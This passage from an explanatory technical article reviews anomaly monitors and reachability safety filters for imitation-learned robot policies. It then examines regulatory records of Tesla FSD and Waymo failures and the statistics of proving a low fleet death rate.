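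FIDeL sets its threshold with conformal prediction. In a simplified version, engineers keep 19 normal demonstrations out of the stored averages, find the highest anomaly score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores. If a new normal run is like the held-back ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. FIDeL refines this by allowing different scores at different moments and in different parts of the image.

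The calculation requires the new run and the held-back ones to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. A change of lighting can break this condition, and so can the policy itself, because its successful runs may look slightly different from the human demonstrations.

Small datasets also limit how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. FIDeL uses half of its demonstrations for the stored averages and splits the rest again. With 40 demonstrations and an equal second split, 10 remain for the final step, and the lowest false-alarm rate they can guarantee is 1 in 11. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures.

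### Separating failures from harmless changes

*RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark of robot-arm videos, notes that an unusual image can be harmless. Some failures are also hard to see. A slightly misplaced part may change far fewer patches of an image than a person walking past in the background. FIDeL therefore sends each flagged image to a vision-language model, along with a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious patches. The model classifies the change as a failure or as harmless.

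Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on ten tasks in which a person controlled the robot, such as making coffee and sorting screws, and on a soldering task performed by a learned policy. The recordings of the ten tasks included both failures and harmless oddities. Before the vision-language check, FIDeL scored an abnormal image higher than a normal one 70.5 per cent of the time on the ten tasks and 86.7 per cent on soldering. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the best earlier method reached 65.2 and 82.6 per cent.

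With the check added, FIDeL flagged 85.8 per cent of the observations that showed a failure and correctly passed 74.8 per cent of the others. The check removed many false alarms but dismissed a few real failures. FIDeL can also miss mistakes in the order of actions. If a robot presses three buttons in the wrong order, each image may still match some moment of a demonstration.

These rates would produce many false alarms if failures were rare. Out of 1,000 observations of which 10 show a failure, FIDeL would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 250, so only about 1 flagged observation in 30 would show a failure. An operator would get fewer than 250 interruptions, because neighbouring images look alike and so false alarms would tend to come in runs.

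Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips and something goes wrong on 20 of them:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The low threshold catches six more failures and causes 88 more false alarms. It is worth using if a missed failure is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which is true of a fall down the stairs but probably not of a scuffed box.

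### When the policy is confidently wrong

Some monitors check the policy's actions instead of the scene. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which checks whether successive action plans agree where they overlap, because a policy in an unfamiliar situation is expected to keep changing its plan. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. When Rolland and colleagues tried the consistency measure alone on the soldering task, it ranked abnormal images above normal ones only 53.6 per cent of the time.

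Ahmed and Begum (2026) got a similar result in *TAIL-Safe* when they trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement between them as the warning sign. This disagreement distinguished unsafe steps from safe ones 52.5 per cent of the time, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Policies trained on the same recordings can have the same gap in what they learned, so their agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe.

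The TAIL-Safe monitor learns from simulated failures. Software builds a three-dimensional copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. The policy attempts the task about 500 times in this copy, with objects moved and noise added, and fails about 40 per cent of the time. Three measurements describe each step: how well the camera sees the object, how much the scene resembles the demonstrations, and how well placed the gripper is to grasp. A network combines them into a score $h$, with weights that depend on the stage of the task, because the gripper normally blocks the camera's view during a grasp.

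A good score now doesn't rule out a failure later in the attempt. TAIL-Safe therefore learns to predict the lowest score still to come:

$$Q_t=\min\left(h_t,\ \gamma Q_{t+1}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the next four scores are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, then $Q$ is already about −0.2 at the first of them. When $Q$ is negative, the software changes the proposed action in small steps, up to ten times, in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest.

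Ahmed and Begum tested TAIL-Safe on two tasks, picking up a sweet and moving one to a bowl. They report that the policy alone succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent of trials and the policy with TAIL-Safe in all of them, including 50 trials of each task on a real arm. The 25 per cent figure can't be exact for 50 trials, as it would mean 12.5 successes, but an improvement this large is hard to dismiss. However, 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6 per cent.

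The assurance applies only while objects stay within 5 centimetres of their original positions and 30 degrees of their original orientations, and remain in the camera's view. The tests that moved LIBERO objects by 14 centimetres or more would be far outside this range. The simulated copy also modelled contact too favourably, predicting success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality.

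It is unclear how much time the warnings leave, because Ahmed and Begum report a lead time of 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. The robot acts every 50 milliseconds, so 410 milliseconds is enough for eight corrected actions, while 23 milliseconds is too short for even one.

The TAIL-Safe paper also compares its method with a learned barrier function. The barrier function detected unsafe steps nearly as well as TAIL-Safe, but its corrections worked only 6.9 per cent of the time. The comparison used TAIL-Safe's own $Q$ to judge whether a correction worked, which favours TAIL-Safe.

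### The loading edge on camera

A monitor that compares scenes with the demonstrations can catch a hazard that nobody listed. If the warehouse robot heads across the loading edge toward a new bay, the view ahead will differ from every demonstration, and the anomaly score may rise enough to stop the robot. But the harmless route to the other new bay will also look unfamiliar, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two routes.

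FIDeL's vision-language model might classify the edge as dangerous, since its training data probably include descriptions of falls and ledges, but it could also classify it as a harmless change of floor. Rolland and colleagues didn't test it on this kind of hazard. Comparing ordinary camera images also won't reveal a danger that looks normal, such as a hot pan.

The alarm also has to come early enough. The heavy robot from the braking example, which needs two metres to stop, will go over the edge if the image becomes unusual only in the last metre. Stopping can itself do harm, as when a robot halts with a soldering iron on a circuit board.

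### Checking each plan before the robot moves

A safety filter can solve the stopping problem by letting a learned policy act only while the robot still has a safe way to stop. The filter in *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks this in advance with reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions the robot could occupy during a movement.

The policy proposes a plan, of which the robot will execute only the first part before planning again. The filter makes two checks:

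1. Does the robot stay clear of every obstacle during that first part?
2. Is there a stopping manoeuvre from the end of that part that also stays clear?

If both answers are yes, the robot executes the first part and the filter stores the new stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise, the robot executes the stopping manoeuvre already stored. The robot starts with a safe manoeuvre and replaces it only with another safe one, so it always has one available.

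Suppose the heavy warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second and executes half a second of its plan at a time. It covers 1 metre before the next check and needs another 2 metres to stop, so the filter accepts the plan only if there are at least 3 metres of clear floor ahead. A filter that checked only the half second about to be executed would accept the plan with just over 1 metre of clear floor left, when the robot could no longer stop in time.

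For a robot arm, checking the planned positions one by one isn't enough, because the arm can hit a wine glass between two positions that are both clear of it. RAIL calculates a region that encloses the arm's whole movement. A joint turning at speed $v$, with an acceleration of at most $a$, turns by at most

$$v\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2$$

in time $\delta$. The filter uses limits like this for every joint to work out where each part of the arm could be. Jung and colleagues took the largest acceleration in the demonstrations as $a$ and added a small margin. The guarantee could therefore fail if the policy moved the arm much more sharply than the expert had.

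### Fewer collisions, fewer completed tasks

Jung and colleagues tested RAIL in two simulated mazes and on a task where a robot arm had to pick up a can among clutter and put it in a bin. They used two common kinds of imitation policy, Diffusion Policy and ACT. A "safe success" is a run that reaches the goal without breaking any safety rule.

| Task and method | Success | Safe success | Steps causing a collision | Average steps |
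|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze: Diffusion Policy | 100% | 15% | 5.7% | 470 |
| Larger maze: backup planner alone | 49% | 49% | 0% | 921 |
| Larger maze: Diffusion Policy with RAIL | 95% | 95% | 0% | 532 |
| Can: Diffusion Policy | 78% | 58% | 27.2% | 723 |
| Can: Diffusion Policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 0% | 1,385 |
| Can: ACT | 74% | 62% | 35.4% | 1,435 |
| Can: ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 0% | 1,294 |

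In the maze, the filter prevented every collision with little downside. The policy could reach the goal but hit the walls, while the backup planner avoided the walls but often got stuck. Results were similar in a smaller maze, where Jung and colleagues also tried a milder safeguard, a classifier that steered the policy towards actions it rated as safe. This raised the safe success rate only from 15 to 18 per cent.

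The filter hurt performance more on the can task, where the unfiltered policies had learned to push clutter out of the way. With the filter, Diffusion Policy completed fewer tasks but more of them safely, and took nearly twice as long. ACT's success rate fell by 16 percentage points and its safe success rate by 4 points, so the filter stopped some runs that would have been safe.

The filter's effect varied a lot between policies. Jung and colleagues tested eight versions of each of four set-ups, and the change in safe success ranged from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 16. With the filter, both kinds of policy did worse when the robot executed 16 steps at a time than when it executed 8, possibly because the filter has to reject the whole sequence if any step is unsafe.

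RAIL was also tested on a real arm that moved an object past wine glasses and stacked blocks. The filter took about 0.4 seconds per plan, and the arm completed the task safely, while the unfiltered policy broke the safety rules. The paper doesn't report the number of trials.

### Filters with imperfect information

In RAIL's simulated tests, the filter received the robot's true state and the position of every obstacle. Ciftci and colleagues tested a different reachability filter on cloned policies and gave it less accurate information. On a real quadrotor, this filter prevented every collision in the simplest layout, but in another layout the quadrotor crashed in two of five flights. The filter used a model in which the quadrotor could tilt instantly, so the filter intervened too late.

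In the taxiing simulation, a filter that received the aircraft's true position kept it on the runway. When the filter had to estimate the position from camera images, it barely helped, even with 10,000 extra training images from all over the runway. When it was trained only on images from the expert's drives, the aircraft left the runway about as often as with no filter. An expert who stays near the centreline produces few images from the edge, so this filter's position estimates were probably least accurate there, where errors matter most.

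A filter also doesn't teach the policy what to do after a correction. After one intervention, the quadrotor swung from one side of the test area to the other until the filter intervened again. The taxiing aircraft stayed on the runway but didn't return to the centreline.

Filters can protect against hazards that the demonstrations don't show how to avoid. In RAIL's maze tests, the demonstrations included collisions with walls, but the filter still prevented every collision because it had a map of the walls. Similarly, if engineers mark the loading edge as forbidden, the filter will stop the robot short of it the first time it heads that way; otherwise, the filter will allow a plan that crosses the edge.

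Drops are especially easy to leave out, because RAIL checks for overlap between the robot and solid objects, and there is nothing solid beyond the edge. Engineers could instead require the sensors to confirm that there is floor under the robot's whole path. Like the floor precondition in a cautious action model, this rule would cover both drops, but only if someone thought to include it and installed a suitable sensor.

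### What engineers have to supply

| Safeguard | Information needed in advance |
|---|---|
| SAFE-GIL | The failure set, an approximate model of the robot's motion and a maximum push from which the expert can recover |
| RECAP | A rule for scoring attempts and people who can take over |
| FIDeL | Normal demonstrations, a written description of the task and how much of the image must look abnormal before an alarm |
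| TAIL-Safe | The three measurements, photographs of the workspace and the range of disturbances to simulate |
| RAIL | The obstacles, a model of the robot's motion, its current state and which contacts to allow |

When Ciftci and colleagues added a filter to their SAFE-GIL policy in the taxiing simulation, the aircraft left the runway less often than with SAFE-GIL alone and performed almost as well. But SAFE-GIL and a filter usually use the same list of hazards, so if the loading edge is missing from that list, neither protects against it.

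A monitor like FIDeL would work better with a filter, because it doesn't need the list. The monitor could trigger a stop when the floor ahead looks unfamiliar, and the filter could provide a stopping manoeuvre that avoids the known obstacles. A person would then have to look at the route and decide whether the robot may continue.

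## Records of deployed systems

Cars in public use encounter hazards that no experimenter chose. Two companies in the United States have both large fleets and long regulatory records. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person supervises. Waymo runs driverless taxis.

### What the developers say they trained

Tesla trains its planner on human driving. In Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describes collecting data on how people drove in complex situations and training a network to mimic them. Tesla used only clips in which the driver had handled the situation well. Its release notes for version 12, in 2024, describe a single network trained on millions of video clips, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Selecting good drives keeps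 bad habits out of the training data, but it also removes some examples of drivers recovering from mistakes.

Tesla's driving system probably relies on more than imitation. Tesla's notes for version 13 mention "reward predictions" for avoiding collisions, and the system uses map data and monitors the driver's attention. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) describes version 15 as an end-to-end driving model, but a trade site's description doesn't establish how Tesla trained it.

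It is less clear from the sources cited here how much of Waymo's deployed planner comes from imitation. Waymo's researchers built *ChauffeurNet* and the planner that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, but those were research systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large network that proposes paths for the car and produces signals for checking them. The company's recall filings also mention behaviour that engineers designed, and its cars can ask a remote worker for help. A mistake by a Waymo car therefore isn't necessarily a failure of learning from demonstrations.

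### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among an estimated 2.88 million equipped cars. They involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most reports describe cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and in at least some incidents the car had stopped completely before it set off.

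Ordinary recordings show many drivers stopping at red lights, so a red light is not an unexhibited hazard. The car may have misread the signal. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about that place contributed, such as the position of the lights or an error in the map. The planner may also have learned a wrong cue, as in the brake-light example. If it had learned to set off when the cars in the next lane do, it would stop at a red light and then drive through it. It seems less likely that the planner copied a human habit, since people who run red lights seldom stop first, except to turn right where that is legal.

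Tesla's logs contain the information that could decide between these explanations. In December 2025, when NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do.

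Tesla asked for more time, telling NHTSA (2026) that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA (2026) later gave it until 13 April to describe its software changes. Tesla may also ask the agency to keep parts of its answers confidential. A year after the investigation opened, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light cases among the regulatory concerns about the company.

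### Glare, dust and trains

NHTSA opened an older investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, in October 2024. After counting nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The analysis began in March 2026 and covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare or dust has degraded the camera's view, and whether it warns the driver. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that Tesla has updated the software, but that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

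This looks like a perception error, though the demonstrations could have contributed. A person can sometimes see through glare that washes out a camera's image. The recording then pairs that image with confident driving, and a planner that copies it learns to keep going when glare obscures the camera's view. Whether this happened in any of the nine crashes is unknown.

Six users of Tesla's FSD told NBC News that the system had failed at railway crossings, and the broadcaster found seven more videos of mishaps, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). The training data may have included too few examples of drivers stopping for trains. Most drives over a crossing involve no train, so a random sample of recordings mostly shows people driving straight across. But a car that failed to detect a flashing signal would also drive on when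 it should stop, and a few videos aren't enough to tell which happened.

### Speed near schools

The best candidate for a habit copied from human drivers is speeding in active school zones, though this has only been alleged. A petition to NHTSA in September 2026 claimed that Tesla's own robotaxis exceed the posted limit there. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars and lists four reports and no crashes. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

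A planner that speeds in a school zone could have learned to do so from human drivers, many of whom speed there. It could also have missed the sign or failed to detect that the zone was active. If the car had registered the lower limit and exceeded it anyway, as the drivers in the training clips did, copying would be the better explanation.

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution. A very careful driver slows down in such a place before any child appears. A recording shows that caution only as a slightly lower speed, and many drivers don't slow down at all. The taxi may have copied ordinary driving, or it may have been going slowly enough that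 nobody could have avoided the collision.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves.

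Waymo designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In September 2025 it deployed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled all 3,067 of them in December.

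If this account is right, a designed rule misfired because another component changed, and the cause was not a hazard missing from the demonstrations or a habit copied from them. The planner could instead have learned to pass stopped buses from human drivers, who also do it, but then the behaviour would probably have appeared before September, unless the planner was also retrained for the new release.

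The violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 by late January. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, reconstructed one of the later cases in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other passenger cars also passed the bus. The immediate cause was the worker's error, although the car wouldn't have needed to send the query if its software had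 identified the bus and its signals with certainty.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 cars and that most of the violations happened after the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the review is also meant to find out what caused them. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

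### Floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This is the closest match to the warehouse's loading edge. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and every version of the software since March 2022.

People often drive through shallow water and seldom through deep water, so recordings mostly show drivers slowing down and carrying on. A planner trained on them could do what the taxi did. Deep water would then be an unexhibited hazard that resembles something familiar and harmless. However, the software had flagged the water as potentially impassable, so Waymo's engineers must have anticipated the danger. The fault was in how the car responded, which the filing doesn't explain. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix,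 it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, which didn't teach them anything about water.

Waymo's taxis have also driven into closed motorway lanes and roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception error, while the second is a problem of weighing dangers against each other, which could come from training or from a hand-set priority. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,871 and a review that began with six events in April.

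In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because they had entered active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then filed another recall over closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

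A second recall filed that day followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had been following the officer's directions until something blocked its view. A human driver would remember that the officer was there. The software may not have kept that information in its state, though the planner could also have had it and used it badly. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

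### What the counts leave out

These numbers can't be turned into rates. The 14 crashes in the red-light investigation would mean about one crash per 7 million miles if FSD had driven 100 million miles in comparable conditions, and about one per 70 million if it had driven a billion. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged. For school buses, the useful measure is how often a Waymo car met a stopped bus, rather than miles driven, and none of the filings include it.

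Supervision also hides failures. If FSD fails to stop for a red light and the driver brakes in time, the regulator may never learn of the mistake. When a crash happens, both the software and the driver have failed. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

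Software changes make it hard to count cases together. Tesla has acted to fix the problem at the Joppa junction, so an absence of further failures there wouldn't show whether the same fault remains elsewhere. The Waymo bus cases before and after November 2025 involve different software, and at least one of the later cases has a different immediate cause.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. Federal rules require them to report certain crashes within one or five days, but NHTSA found that Tesla had filed many reports several months late, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*. The published reports can omit essential details. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the record doesn't show whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot.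 *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar uncertainty in redacted federal records. If the system was Autopilot, a crash isn't necessarily evidence about FSD's learned planner.

### Miles without a death

Even complete records would need a very large number of miles to establish a low death rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The reasoning is the same as for a rare hazard missing from the demonstrations, with miles in place of trips. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true death rate per mile is below $r$, a fleet must drive $n$ independent miles without a death, where

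$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than people would take far longer, because the comparison needs enough deaths to estimate the fleet's rate accurately.

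| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries are frequent enough that their rate can be measured in a large fleet. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and, at about two million more a week, would have passed 161 million in early 2026. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, but the distance is long enough to detect a difference of that size.

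The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the software keeps changing. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the true death rate for that release could still have been as high as 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate.

An average over all miles can also hide a specific danger. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations involved no collisions, so they added nothing to its crash rate.
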